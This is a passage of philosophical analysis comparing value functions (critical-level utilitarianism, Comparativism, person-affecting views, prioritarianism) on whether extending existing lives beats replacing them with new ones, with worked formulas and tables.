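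The method works only if times are separable. Each moment must have a value that does not depend on what happens at other moments, and those values together must determine the value of the whole history. Broome, in *Population, separability, and discounting*, states the condition algebraically. Let *w*₁₂ be the welfare of the first person at the second time, with a special symbol in its place if that person does not exist then. Times are separable if the value of a history has the form

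*V* = *F*(*v*₁(*w*₁₁, *w*₂₁, …), *v*₂(*w*₁₂, *w*₂₂, …), …)

where *v*₁ depends only on the first time, *v*₂ only on the second, and *F* combines the results.

To show what this leaves out, Broome compares two worlds in which exactly two people are alive at every time, each with welfare *w*. In one world everyone lives for two years, and in the other everyone lives for four. As in year 150 of the pure case, the snapshots match, so a separable function has to rank the worlds equally. The moments of birth and death do not distinguish the worlds either, because Broome stipulates that each newcomer appears at the exact midnight when someone else ceases to exist.

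Broome thinks the world with longer lives is better, and concludes that times are not separable. He calls the opposing view, that welfare matters but how it is divided into lives does not, "separatism". The simplest separatist theory is the total view. Broome rejects separatism as implausible but does not claim to have refuted it, and he allows that someone might defend it with arguments like Derek Parfit's about the unimportance of personal identity. Someone who accepts the total view can therefore accept his analysis but deny that the world with longer lives is better.

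People who dislike separatism have looked for ways to keep the snapshots, such as counting a person's life expectancy as part of their health at each moment. Broome replies that a theorist can always divide up a value on paper. We could assign everyone a share of the value of biodiversity and call it part of their welfare, but that would not make it so. The theorist would have to show that the value really belongs where it was assigned, and longevity seems to belong to a life as a whole.

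The philosopher Iwao Hirose proposes recording a loss at the moment of death, equal to the welfare the person would have enjoyed by living on. In the world of two-year lives, each year then contains 2*w* of welfare and a loss of 2*w*, for a total of zero. The world of four-year lives scores 2*w* a year, so it is better. Broome objects that this counts the benefit of a longer life twice, since extending someone's life already adds the welfare of the extra years. He imagines people who could live on for two miserable years after two good ones. If they die before the miserable years, each year scores 2*w* − 2*w* = 0. If they live on, each year scores 2*w* − ½*w* = 1½*w*, so Hirose's method ranks living through the miserable years above dying before them. A defender could perhaps count a loss only for good years that were really available, but that would not answer the objection about double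 counting.

Broome also considers subtracting a fixed amount for each life at the time of the person's death. The penalty of 5 in the swap example works much the same way. The agent can keep a running total, adding welfare as minds enjoy it and subtracting 5 whenever one ends, without waiting for the whole history to finish. But it has to compare each moment with the next, because B's welfare at a single moment doesn't show whether A had to end first.

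### The overwritten brain

Valuing moments leads to a stranger conclusion in an argument from an online discussion of utilitarianism. In the argument, a computer simulates the brain of a reasonably happy person. The program reads the brain's current state, calculates the next state and writes it to a separate block of memory. The two blocks then swap roles, and the following state overwrites the old one. Each step in this person's life therefore destroys the previous state.

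If value attaches to momentary states, the argument goes, then a utility maximiser should allow an update only when the new state is worth more than the old one. Writing *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ for the successive states, the simulation should keep running only if

*u*(*s*₀) < *u*(*s*₁) < *u*(*s*₂) < …

Nobody expects a contented person to become more valuable every fraction of a second. That would have odd effects. For example, someone running several simulated people on unreliable hardware might have to erase a young one and use its memory to back up an old one, whose value had been climbing for longer.

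One participant replied that value can attach to processes, which take time, rather than to instants, and that calculating the next state from the last is part of the process of living. The argument's proponent asked what counts as a process, since a computer calculating the same state over and over would also be one. The proponent added that with unlimited memory we would keep the old states, so there must be some trade-off between the old state, the new state and the cost of storage, and a utilitarian should be able to say how often to make a backup. The participant replied that running further calculations from a backup might or might not create more people. Philosophers of mind dispute this, but the question gives no reason to think that each person's value must keep rising.

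The reply seems right about the main argument. Suppose that each step of the simulation contains *h* units of welfare. After *n* steps the history contains *nh*, and one more step brings it to (*n* + 1)*h*, although the person is no happier than before. Overwriting the old state deletes data but does not undo the welfare the person has already enjoyed. Even the total view, which is separable by times, adds up welfare over a history in this way. The argument works only against someone who values just the latest state, and hardly anyone does.

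The rejoinder about backups is a fair request for detail, but it doesn't show inconsistency. If making a backup lowers utility by *c*, the chance of a failure is *p*, and a failure without a backup would lower utility by *L* more than a failure with one, the agent should make a backup when *pL* is greater than *c*. *L* is hard to determine because a mind restored from yesterday's backup might be the same person missing a day or a new person with the original's memories, and the formula leads to different decisions in the two cases. Someone has to decide which it is, and also whether endlessly repeating one happy moment keeps adding value, because the axioms permit either answer to each question.

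### Can redescription make any preference consistent?

The swap agent escaped the charge of contradiction because we described the outcomes more finely. Broome points out that people can abuse this move. Filipović (2024) sets out Broome's example in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down mountaineering to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, yet they make some sense. The usual remedy is to split "home" into two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. Maurice then ranks staying at home without cowardice first, Rome second, mountaineering third and staying at home out of cowardice last.

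But this can make anyone's preferences consistent, so transitivity no longer rules anything out. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can split A into "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C". Ranking the first at the top and the second at the bottom removes the cycle. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. The same kind of split makes Herb's preferences consistent too.

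Broome directs this argument at philosophers who follow David Hume in thinking that no preference is irrational in itself. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who accept no further limits on preference, from moderate ones, who add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. If transitivity is empty, the moderate position is no different from the extreme one. Broome's solution is to accept rational requirements of indifference, which forbid a person to prefer one outcome to another unless the outcomes differ in a way that justifies the preference. For Broome, that means they must differ in how good they are. Accepting these requirements means admitting that some individual preferences are irrational after all.

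A critic of the swap agent might try to use such a requirement to argue that, apart from the small gains in welfare, a rational agent must be indifferent between keeping A and reaching an A-like mind through two endings. A separatist could argue this, but Broome could not easily do so, because he thinks that one long life is better than several short ones that fill the same time. On his view, the number of endings affects how good a history is. The critic would have to show that it doesn't before appealing to rationality.

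Filipović finds this kind of circularity throughout Broome's proposal. Suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly because he had just refused to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly justifies his preference, we need to know whether it makes staying at home worse. But it is hard to see how we could know this without first deciding whether his preference is reasonable.

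James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean by proposing a test. If Maurice's ranking is genuine, he must also prefer blameless home to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because choosing home over mountaineering makes staying home cowardly. But he can imagine it, and his answer shows whether his preferences are transitive. Filipović replies that Herb can also pass the test by reporting equally peculiar imaginary preferences. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that reasonable people can fail it. Mauricette has the same cycle of preferences as Maurice, but she has it because Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem as sensible as his, but nothing suggests she would give the answer Dreier requires.

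The case of the swap agent does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. Maurice and Herb describe their outcomes by mentioning the options they turned down. The swap histories differ in how many minds end, and they would differ in this way whatever else was on offer. At the outset, an agent could actually face a choice between any two of the three histories. If it chose keeping A over one swap, one swap over two, and two swaps over keeping A, its choices would form a cycle. Mentioning the endings would not remove the cycle, because the descriptions already include them.

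Mamou's own answer is that Broome expects too much of decision theory. The theory takes as given a description of the outcomes that includes everything the agent cares about. It can detect inconsistencies, but choosing the description requires a separate theory, which nobody has yet worked out. Maurice may choose either the coarse description or the fine one, but he may not claim that both are complete. On this account, the observer of the swap agent used the wrong description, because it omitted something the agent cares about. Filipović objects that Herb also cares about which shares appear next to Fiat, so Herb's cycle would count as consistent too.

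Filipović would rather give up fine-grained redescription and accept that rationality does not require transitivity in every domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that others treat expected utility theory as a way of organising an agent's beliefs and desires, not as a standard anyone could fail to meet. On that reading, the preference for continuing a mind is coherent simply because every preference is.

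### Absolute priority for existing minds

In the swap example, a large enough benefit outweighs an ending. Some people will find that unacceptable and say that no gain in welfare could justify ending an existing mind. This is lexical priority, which McMahan discussed as a way for Singer to protect existing preferences. Lexical priority conflicts with the Archimedean axiom.

In the worst of three possible outcomes, an existing mind ends. In the middle one, nothing changes. In the best, the only change is that somebody gets a small benefit. The axiom requires some lottery between the worst and the best to be exactly as good as the middle one, but absolute priority rules this out. If the probability of the worst outcome is zero, the lottery is simply the best outcome, which is better than the middle one. At any probability above zero, however small, absolute priority makes the lottery worse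 than the middle one.

Even an enormous penalty for an ending does not rule out the gamble. If the middle outcome has utility 0, the best 1 and the worst −*L*, an agent who maximises expected utility will take the gamble whenever the probability of the worst outcome is below 1/(1 + *L*). If *L* is 999,999, the agent accepts any risk smaller than one in a million for the small benefit.

It is possible to put numbers on lexical priority when nothing is uncertain. Let *n* be the number of endings in a history and *w* its total welfare, which we can assume is never negative. The score

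−*n* + *w*/(1 + *w*)

always ranks the history with fewer endings higher, because the fraction never reaches 1, and it uses welfare to break ties. But its expected value gives the wrong advice about risk. A history with no endings and a welfare of 1 scores 0.5. Consider a gamble that yields a welfare of 3 for certain, with a 10% chance of one ending. Its expected score is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × (−0.25) = 0.65, so the agent should gamble, which absolute priority forbids.

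No formula that gives each option a single real number can represent the ranking of an agent that always prefers the lower probability of an ending and considers welfare only when the probabilities are equal. For each probability, the formula would have to score a welfare of 1 above a welfare of 0, which leaves an interval between the two scores. Intervals for different probabilities could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction (a ratio of whole numbers). But there are more probabilities between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, since the fractions can be put in a numbered list and the probabilities cannot. Pairs of numbers can represent the ranking if the agent compares the first number in each pair and uses the second only to break ties.

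This may not worry someone who believes in absolute priority. The ranking is complete and transitive, so the simple money pump does not work on it. Some people also reject the Archimedean axiom, saying they would not accept any chance of death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, although it slightly increases their chance of being killed by a car.

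Risk is the main difficulty for absolute priority, because very many ordinary acts carry some tiny chance of killing an innocent person. The smallest difference in that chance would settle every decision, and welfare would almost never matter. Bartha and DesRoches have defended a lexical theory for catastrophic risks. Stefánsson has criticised it as hypersensitive to trivial differences in value, and they and Daniel Steel have since tried to answer that criticism. Assigning a large but finite disvalue to each ending avoids this problem, but it allows some benefits to outweigh the ending of a mind.

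A utility function can also depend on who ends the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an outcome that includes the fact that the agent lied, not just that somebody did. Likewise, an agent might assign much lower utility to killings they commit than to killings by others, and so refuse to kill one person to stop a stranger from killing two. But different agents would then rank the same history differently, so such a function represents one agent's preferences and cannot serve as a shared ranking of outcomes from better to worse.

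### Anonymity

Moral rankings usually have to satisfy an anonymity axiom, which is not one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It requires that the value of a history stay the same when people swap lives. If Ann has a life worth 80 and Ben a life worth 20, the history is exactly as good as one in which Ben has the first life and Ann the second. A moral ranking that satisfies this axiom therefore cannot protect mind A just because it is A.

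It may look as though anonymity makes everyone replaceable, but it does not. In Arrhenius's pure case, replacement produces twice as many lives as life extension, and no exchange of names can change that. If we deduct a fixed 10 from each life, as in Broome's formula, the totals are

replacement: 10 billion × (100 − 10) = 900 billion

life extension: 5 billion × (200 − 10) = 950 billion

and life extension is better, although the formula ignores who anyone is. An anonymous ranking may count how many lives there are and how long they last.

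A critic needs a stronger condition to rule out the preference for life extension. Arrhenius identifies one, which he calls Neutrality. Under this condition, two outcomes are equally good, other things being equal, if they contain the same total welfare and welfare is perfectly equal in each. Neutrality makes the pure case a tie, but it is close to what the critic set out to prove. Anyone who prefers life extension can reject it and keep anonymity.

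Anonymity applied separately at each moment would also prevent a ranking from caring about replacement. We could then give the x-people's second century to the y-people by changing the names at midnight in year 100, and the ranking would have to treat the two histories alike. But ordinary anonymity covers only exchanges of whole lives, so someone who accepts it has no reason to accept exchanges of parts of lives.

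Ordinary anonymity is a problem for people who want to protect those who already exist. Suppose Ann is born first and Ben appears when she dies. In one history Ann lives for 80 years and Ben for 20. In the other Ann lives for 20 years and Ben for 80. If a moral ranking depends only on the welfare in each life and not on dates, anonymity makes these histories equally good. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each ending leaves them equal, because they contain the same number of endings. Yet in year 20 Ann is alive and could lose 60 more years, while Ben does not exist yet. Anonymity does not constrain Ann's own preferences, so she may rank the first history far above the second without violating any axiom of rational preference.

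## Which value functions prefer continuing a life, and what do they cost?

In Arrhenius's pure case, deducting 10 units from every life puts life extension 50 billion units ahead of replacement. This deduction comes from critical-level utilitarianism, which Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed in 1984 and Broome later developed. Other theories also favour extension because they count the losses of people who are replaced. But a theory that gives weight to how welfare is distributed among lives can favour replacement.

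### A deduction for every life

If *k* is the critical level and *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the lifetime welfare of each person, the value of an outcome is

*V* = (*u*₁ − *k*) + (*u*₂ − *k*) + …

Adding a life at exactly *k* makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Adding a life below *k* makes it worse, even if the life is good for the person who lives it. In the pure case, let replacement contain 2*n* lives with welfare *w* each, and let extension contain *n* lives with welfare 2*w* each. Then

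replacement: 2*n*(*w* − *k*) = 2*nw* − 2*nk*

extension: *n*(2*w* − *k*) = 2*nw* − *nk*

and extension is better by *nk*. The welfare cancels out, leaving one deduction for each extra life.

Length itself does not affect the formula's ranking. Arrhenius points out that the formula would still favour the second outcome if the x-people in it lived for only 100 years but had twice the welfare. It also favours lives of 1,000 years over twice as many lives of 500 years. Broome doubts that giving a 100-year-old another century is better than having a new person live for a century, but the formula implies that it is.

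The formula needs the same-life relation to count the lives but does not need cross-outcome identity. It would rank the pure case the same way if the two outcomes had nobody in common, so that no one was worse off in either.

Bykvist (2007), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral*, thinks this misses the point. When a couple must choose between prolonging their child's life and having another baby, many people care that the existing child will be worse off if they choose the baby, whereas the baby will not be worse off if they never have it. Arrhenius tests this with a variant in which the couple will have a second child either way, and one of the two children will live longer. Critical-level utilitarianism ranks the two outcomes equally, but Arrhenius expects most people to favour the child who already exists.

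Broome (2005) suggests that we are willing to prolong lives but reluctant to create them because we think adding a person to the world is in itself ethically neutral. Critical-level utilitarianism keeps only a little of that idea, since it makes adding a person neutral at just one level of welfare.

It does not protect the couple's existing child very well, either. Arrhenius supposes that the child will have 80 very good years if there is no baby and 41 if there is, and that the baby will have 80. Even with a critical level as high as 40 good years, the formula favours having the baby:

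| | First child | Second child | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baby | 80 − 40 = 40 | none | 40 |
| Baby | 41 − 40 = 1 | 80 − 40 = 40 | 41 |

In general, a newcomer with *w* good years justifies taking *L* years from an existing person whenever *w* − *k* is greater than *L*. To rule out the baby here, *k* must be above 41. If the baby would take only ten years from the first child, *k* must be above 70.

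### The Sadistic Conclusion

A high critical level has a disturbing effect on the value of adding people. Suppose *k* is 40, and we can add either one person whose life is so full of suffering that its welfare is −100, or fifteen people who will each have 30 good years. The changes in value are

one tormented person: −100 − 40 = −140

fifteen happy people: 15 × (30 − 40) = −150

so it is better to add the tormented person. Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. It has no upper limit, because small deficits add up. However many people suffer, and however badly, some large enough population of good lives just below the critical level is worse. Arrhenius considers this a decisive reason to reject the theory.

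The deduction also favours concentrating suffering in fewer lives. With *k* at 40, ten people at −10 each score −500, while five people at −50 each score −450. The second outcome counts as better although it contains two and a half times as much suffering.

Lowering *k* makes these results less extreme but brings back what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population of people whose lives are barely above the critical level is better than a smaller population of people with wonderful lives. This is tolerable if lives at the critical level are fairly good, but much less so if they are mediocre. Bykvist therefore thinks Broome must accept either a repugnant conclusion or a sadistic one. Broome replies that the critical level is vague, and that a wide enough band of vagueness softens both conclusions. But Broome admits that a wide band also has "incredible" implications, and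 Thornley objects that it lets lives with nothing good or bad in them cancel out goodness elsewhere.

Bykvist advises setting *k* at the level of a life that is neutral for the person who lives it, and accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. The *nk* term then no longer favors continuing a life over replacing it. In Broome's smallest example, either one person lives through four periods or two people live through two periods each, with welfare 1 in every period. The values are 4 − *k* and 4 − 2*k*, which are equal when *k* is zero.

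Broome has a separate argument for a positive *k*. He suggests that a life that is neutral at every moment may be as bad as one spent entirely in a coma, and that it would be better if such a life never started. Bykvist asks what kind of badness this could be. The life can't be bad for the person, since it is neutral for them by definition. It might be bad because it is meaningless, but the pattern of welfare in a life doesn't determine whether it is meaningless. Someone whose struggles exactly cancel their pleasures could also score zero at every moment while doing something worthwhile. So Broome would have to accept that something besides welfare matters, which he is reluctant to do. Others who favor critical levels need not share his reluctance.

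Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by welfare per life, also prefers extension in the pure case, by 200 to 100. Like the critical-level formula, it relies only on the same-life relation. Arrhenius sets it aside because it can favour adding very bad lives. If everyone has a welfare of −100, for instance, adding people at −90 raises the average.

### Counting it against an outcome that someone loses

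Julian Savulescu and Nick Bostrom, among others, suggested to Arrhenius that an outcome is worse if people in it are worse off than they could have been. Arrhenius calls this view Comparativism. On this view, a person is harmed if they would have been better off in another available outcome, however happy they are. People who never exist are not harmed, because the comparison requires a person to exist in both outcomes.

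Arrhenius leaves open how to combine welfare and harm. Lewis, in *How much life does a man need?*, offers a formula that amounts to

*V* = *W* − *cH*

where *W* is total welfare, *H* is the sum of everyone's shortfalls from the best they could have had, and *c* is the weight of harm. In the pure case, each x-person loses 100 units through replacement. If *c* is 1, replacement scores 1,000 − 500 = 500 billion and extension scores 1,000 billion. The y-people have no complaint about extension, since they don't exist in it.

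This calculation uses the same-life relation to add up each person's lifetime welfare, and cross-outcome identity to determine whose totals to compare. The calculation can also cover future people. Arrhenius imagines a woman who can implant two fertilised eggs and have two children who live for 100 years each, or implant one and have a child who lives for 200, thanks to a therapy that is safe only in single pregnancies. One child exists either way and is better off as the only child, so Comparativism favours implanting one egg.

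### The cycle and its repair

If we apply Comparativism to two outcomes at a time, it can produce a cycle. Arrhenius gives an example with three groups of people, where a dash means that the group never exists:

| Outcome | x-people | y-people | z-people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 5 | – | 15 |
| Q | – | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| R | 5 | – | 10 | 15 |

Only the y-people exist in both P and Q, and they do better in Q, so Q is better than P. For the same reason, the z-people make R better than Q, and the x-people make P better than R. This ranking is a cycle, so no utility function can represent it.

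We can fix this by comparing each person's welfare with the best they could have had in any available outcome. Each outcome then contains one harm of 5 and scores 15 − 5 = 10, so all three are equally good. The result in the pure case doesn't change, because that case has only two outcomes.

But a score now depends on which other options are available. Suppose we add a fourth option, S, in which only the x-people exist and they have 15. The x-people then have a complaint about P and a larger one about R. With *c* at 1, P scores 5, Q scores 10, R scores 5 and S scores 15. Adding S has made R worse than Q, although the two were equally good before and nothing in either has changed.

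Arrhenius replies that these outcomes differ from the earlier ones, because we can describe an outcome partly by the set of options it belongs to. That removes the contradiction, but it is the kind of redescription that made Maurice's preferences consistent, and the swap agent's preferences were consistent without it. Repaired Comparativism assigns a consistent number to each combination of a history and a set of options, but not to each history alone.

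This dependence on which options are available sometimes looks reasonable. Lewis supposes that one person has welfare 3 whatever happens, and that a second could have welfare 1 or 5 or never exist. If the only choice is whether to create the second person at 1, creating them is better, by 4 to 3. If 5 is also possible, creating them at 1 scores 4 − 4 = 0, which is worse than creating nobody. Many people take a similar view of having a child in bad circumstances when one could easily have waited.

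Lewis's next case is harder to accept. An existing person can have welfare 10 alone, or 11 alongside three new people, one of whom has welfare 10 and the others 1 each. There may be several versions of the second option, which differ only in which newcomer gets the 10:

| Versions available | Score of staying alone | Score of each version |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 − 1 = 9 | 23 |
| Two | 10 − 1 = 9 | 23 − 9 = 14 |
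| Three | 10 − 1 = 9 | 23 − 18 = 5 |

With three versions available, the existing person should stay alone, even though in every other option everyone would be happy and the existing person would be better off. The only change is in which newcomers could have been lucky. Each time we add another newcomer, and a version in which that newcomer is the lucky one, the score falls by 8. Eventually it falls below the score of a population in torment, provided that the tormented people appear in no other option.

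Lewis considers measuring harm against a person's average welfare across the options in which they exist, rather than their highest welfare. This fixes the case above but creates other problems. Take 100 possible people and 100 options, in each of which a different person has 10 and the rest have 1. Each option contains 109 units of welfare and scores 100.09. Now take 99 other people and 99 options, in each of which a different person has 100 and the rest have 1. Each of these contains 198 units but scores only 100. The theory ranks the first options higher even though they contain 89 fewer units of welfare, and Lewis concludes that it cannot securely support life extension. A different measure of harm might do better, but Lewis suspects it would be too convoluted to express what people originally meant by harm.

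### How much should harm weigh?

Comparativism can also rank one outcome below another in which everyone is worse off. Suppose a person could have 10 or 6, and a third option contains a different person with 5. The second option scores 6 − 4 = 2, because the person gets 4 less than they could have had, and the third scores 5. This matters little if the first option is easy to get, since anyone would choose it. Arrhenius worries about cases where the first option is possible but unlikely. One reply is to measure harm by expected welfare. If an attempt to secure the 10 has a 10% chance of success, and the person will never exist if it fails, the attempt gives them an expected welfare of 1. On this measure, receiving 6 for certain does not harm them.

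Arrhenius finds another of its results even odder for a theory meant to favour long lives. A country can adopt an energy policy that lengthens the lives of its present people but leaves waste that shortens the lives of future people. The policy also changes which future people will exist. If present people have 12 and future people 8 with the policy, and each group has 10 without it, then adopting the policy scores 20 and rejecting it scores 20 − 2 = 18. Even if the waste reduces the future people to 7, the policy still scores higher, 19 to 18, although it leads to less welfare, less life and more inequality.

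Enough newcomers can also outweigh the people whom Comparativism was supposed to protect. In Arrhenius's example, ten existing people can have long lives worth 10 each, or short lives worth 1 each alongside 200 new people whose lives are also worth 1. With *c* at 1, the values are

long lives: 10 × 10 = 100

short lives: (10 × 1) − (10 × 9) + (200 × 1) = 120

so the short lives win, although each existing person loses nine tenths of their welfare. A greater weight for harm only raises the number of newcomers required. At a weight of 1, any number above 180 is enough. At a weight of 10 it is any number above 990, and at a weight of 100 any number above 9,090.

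Absolute priority for avoiding harm would stop this, but then even trivial harms would outweigh everything else. Suppose one existing person can avoid a pinprick on her fifth birthday, but vast numbers of future people will then have lives barely worth living. If she gets the pinprick, a different, equally large population will have excellent lives. Absolute priority favours sparing her the pinprick.

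Arrhenius ends with a dilemma. If harm weighs a great deal, Comparativism strongly supports life extension but gives unacceptable results in cases like these. If harm weighs little, it avoids those results but supports life extension only weakly. Neither side involves a contradiction. Someone who already believes, as McMahan does, that enough new lives can outweigh one existing life could choose a moderate weight and accept a milder form of both problems.

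### Counting only those who exist anyway

A strict person-affecting view relies only on what McMahan calls narrow reasons, so it compares two outcomes by adding up the gains and losses of the people who exist in both. In the pure case, only the x-people count. Each of them gains 100 units from extension, so the view favors extension no matter how many y-people there are. Like Comparativism, the view relies on both relations.

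One way to repair a value function that neglects miserable newcomers is to say that existing is worse for them than never existing. But Bykvist and Campbell explain in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons* that this seems to require things to be better or worse for people in worlds where they do not exist. The philosopher Ingmar Persson accepts that, and holds that merely possible people can be worse off for not existing. Broome and Bykvist think that nobody can have a level of welfare, even zero, without existing.

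Another repair appeals to complaints. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would create Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists to complain, whereas a miserable person who was created would exist to complain. Melinda Roberts draws a similar distinction in a view she calls Variabilism, on which a loss matters only in outcomes where the person who bears it exists. The miserable person's loss from being created therefore matters, but Eve's loss of 60 happy years does not, because she doesn't exist in the outcome where she loses them.

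The drawback of this repair is that adding happy people still has no value. Chappell (2016), in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, tests this with a case in which a colony of flourishing people will appear in some unreachable realm unless you pick and eat a particular apple. Chappell thinks it would be wrong to eat the apple, and attributes most of our reluctance to require people to have children to the burdens of pregnancy and parenthood. The colony would burden nobody, and the apple hardly seems a good enough reason to prevent it.

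Strict views also lead to cycles, and giving some weight to total welfare doesn't remove them. Lewis multiplies the total by 10 and adds the welfare of everyone who exists in both of the outcomes under comparison, so that those people count for 11 units each where newcomers count for 10. These are four of Lewis's outcomes:

| Outcome | Person a | Person b | Person c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
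| 1 | 100 | 50 | – | 150 |
| 2 | – | 70 | 79 | 149 |
| 3 | 49 | – | 99 | 148 |
| 4 | 99 | 48 | – | 147 |

Each step down the table lowers total welfare by one unit, which subtracts 10 points. But the one person who exists both before and after the step gains at least 20, so each outcome ranks above the one before it. At the end, a and b are both worse off than at the start. A strict view also ranks each outcome above the one before it.

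The example is a weaker objection when the people involved are already alive. Once a and b exist, no later choice can produce a history in which a never lived, so nobody can take the first step of the cycle. The cycle is a problem only for someone who is planning for future people and compares outcomes two at a time.

### Chappell's two kinds of reason

Chappell proposes giving extra weight to the interests of people who exist, or will exist, whatever we decide. Like McMahan, Chappell combines impersonal reasons with person-directed ones. Both kinds favour prolonging an existing life, but only the impersonal kind favours creating a new one.

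Chappell does not say how much extra weight to give existing people. If they count double, the x-people's second century is worth 1,000 billion in the pure case and the y-people's century is worth 500 billion, so extension is better. Replacing a woman who has 40 good years left with a single newcomer is worse if the newcomer would live for fewer than 80. But in the couple's choice, the first child's loss of 39 years counts as 78, and the baby's 80 years still outweigh it. The weight must be a little over 2 to favor the first child. As on McMahan's view, enough newcomers can still outweigh an existing person.

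Like Comparativism, the proposal relies on both relations. We have to know which people exist whatever we choose, and which future years would belong to them.

The evidence for extra weight is mixed. Roberts asks us to compare improving the life of Ann, whose welfare is near zero, with creating Ben at the level Ann would reach. Nearly everyone would help Ann, but Chappell points out that a special concern for the badly off would explain this reaction on its own. Chappell finds it less clear that we should favour Annabelle, who is already very well off and could become even better off, over Ben. The x-people have already had 100 good years, so they are more like Annabelle than Ann, and anyone who hesitates about Annabelle has some reason to hesitate about the pure case too.

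Giving existing people extra weight can also lead to predictable regret when a possible person would be miserable. Suppose we must choose between preventing a miserable person, Moe, from coming into existence and preventing a smaller harm to Ann. If we discount Moe's interests because he doesn't exist yet, we may spare Ann and let him come into existence. His interests will then count in full, and we will regret the choice. Chappell suggests discounting people's interest in coming into existence but not their interest in avoiding it. This asymmetry is less arbitrary than it looks if we accept a general principle against doing what we know we will regret.

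The same principle is also relevant to the agent that protects whichever mind currently exists and so comes to reject its own plan to replace B. Chappell's view avoids that reversal because B was going to take over from A whatever the agent did, so B counts in full from the start. But the reversal returns if creating B is part of the plan. Before B exists, creating B and later replacing B with somebody slightly better off can look better than creating B and leaving B alone. Once B exists, B has extra weight and the replacement looks wrong.

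The ranking also depends on who makes it. Chappell compares the actual world with one in which Bob has always existed in Ann's place and lives equally well. People attached to Ann can reasonably regard Bob's world as lamentable because she is missing. People attached to Bob in that world could say the same about ours. Each group can have a consistent utility function, but the two functions rank the worlds differently, so this part of the view violates anonymity and cannot provide a shared moral ranking.

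Chappell's preference for a single long life disappears if nobody exists yet. Chappell considers creating Ann with welfare 10, creating Ann with 1 and Ben with 9, or creating nobody. The first two options tie at 10 because no one person exists in all three. Comparativism ranks the first above the second because Ann is 9 units worse off in the second, and critical-level utilitarianism does so because the first contains only one life. Chappell can break the tie by appealing to regret, because creating Ann with 1 would give us a reason to wish we had chosen otherwise.

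### The case for new lives

Lewis argues that years are worth more in new lives than in old ones. The argument starts from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In Lewis's version, the value of an outcome is

*V* = *G*(*u*₁) + *G*(*u*₂) + …

where *G* always rises with lifetime welfare but rises more slowly as welfare grows. The first ten units in a life therefore add more value than the next ten. If *G* is the square root, the pure case gives

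replacement: 10 billion × √100 = 100 billion

extension: 5 billion × √200 ≈ 71 billion

and replacement is clearly better. The universe can support only a finite amount of life, Lewis adds, so longer lives for us will generally mean fewer lives for others. Lewis concludes that life extension is immoral. The formula relies on the same-life relation, since it has to add up each life before applying *G*, but it does not use cross-outcome identity.

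It can have severe implications for existing people. Suppose a woman has had 40 good years and could have 40 more. Her whole life would contribute √80, or about 8.9. If she dies now, she contributes √40, or about 6.3, and a newcomer needs only seven good years to make up the difference. With a gentler curve than the square root, the newcomer would need more good years, but any such curve gives the newcomer an advantage.

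Lewis supports the general idea with a house fire in which we can save either an 80-year-old or a 20-year-old, each of whom would live ten more years. Most people would save the younger one, who has had less life. But the 20-year-old already exists and will have had a short life if we do not help. Chappell holds that people who never exist have no welfare rather than low welfare, so concern for the badly off gives us no reason to create them. Lewis's formula makes the early units of welfare in any life worth more, without reference to people's claims. Whether prioritarianism supports replacement therefore depends on whether it is a concern for people who are badly off or a rule for valuing units of welfare.

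Lewis also has an argument for someone whose concern is for people. Ten possible people must choose between two arrangements without knowing which of the ten they will be. In one, the first person lives for 700 years and the others never exist. In the other, all ten live for 70 years each. Lewis thinks they would prefer a guaranteed 70 years to a one-in-ten chance of 700. But this treats never existing as losing a lottery, which Broome and Bykvist deny. Lewis answers that someone who never opened an account at a bank has zero holdings there, and that welfare may work the same way.

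Both arguments seem to recommend making lives as short as possible. Two lives of 40 years would be better than one of 80, four of 20 would be better still, and so on down to fractions of a second. Lewis calls this "Logan's sprint", and replies that childhood is partly an investment in the greater goods of adult life. Lifetime welfare therefore grows faster than age at first, and very short lives waste the investment. Later years add less, on Lewis's account, because people do the most valuable things first. Lewis guesses that the best average lifespan is 50 to 60 years, shorter than most of us can expect, and concedes that the argument would fail if later years were as valuable as earlier ones. In the pure case they are, by stipulation, so Lewis's reply gives no reason there to stop shortening lives.

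Someone could combine Lewis's curve with a critical level by deducting *G*(*k*) from the value of each life. Arrhenius mentions that critical-level theorists have proposed a view of this kind. With the square root, the function favours extension in the pure case only if *k* is above about 34 units, a third of the welfare in one of the 100-year lives. A prioritarian who wants to favour life extension therefore needs a fairly high critical level, which implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

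| View | Better in the pure case | Relations it uses | A main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical-level utilitarianism | Extension | Same-life | Adding tormented people can be better than adding happy ones |
| Average utilitarianism | Extension | Same-life | Adding miserable people can improve a miserable world |
| Comparativism | Extension | Both | The ranking changes with the options available |
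| Strict person-affecting view | Extension | Both | Happy newcomers count for nothing, and rankings can form cycles |
| Chappell's partiality | Extension | Both | The ranking depends on who already exists |
| Lewis's prioritarianism | Replacement | Same-life | A short new life can outweigh decades of an existing one |

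## What exactly is lost when a similar mind takes over?

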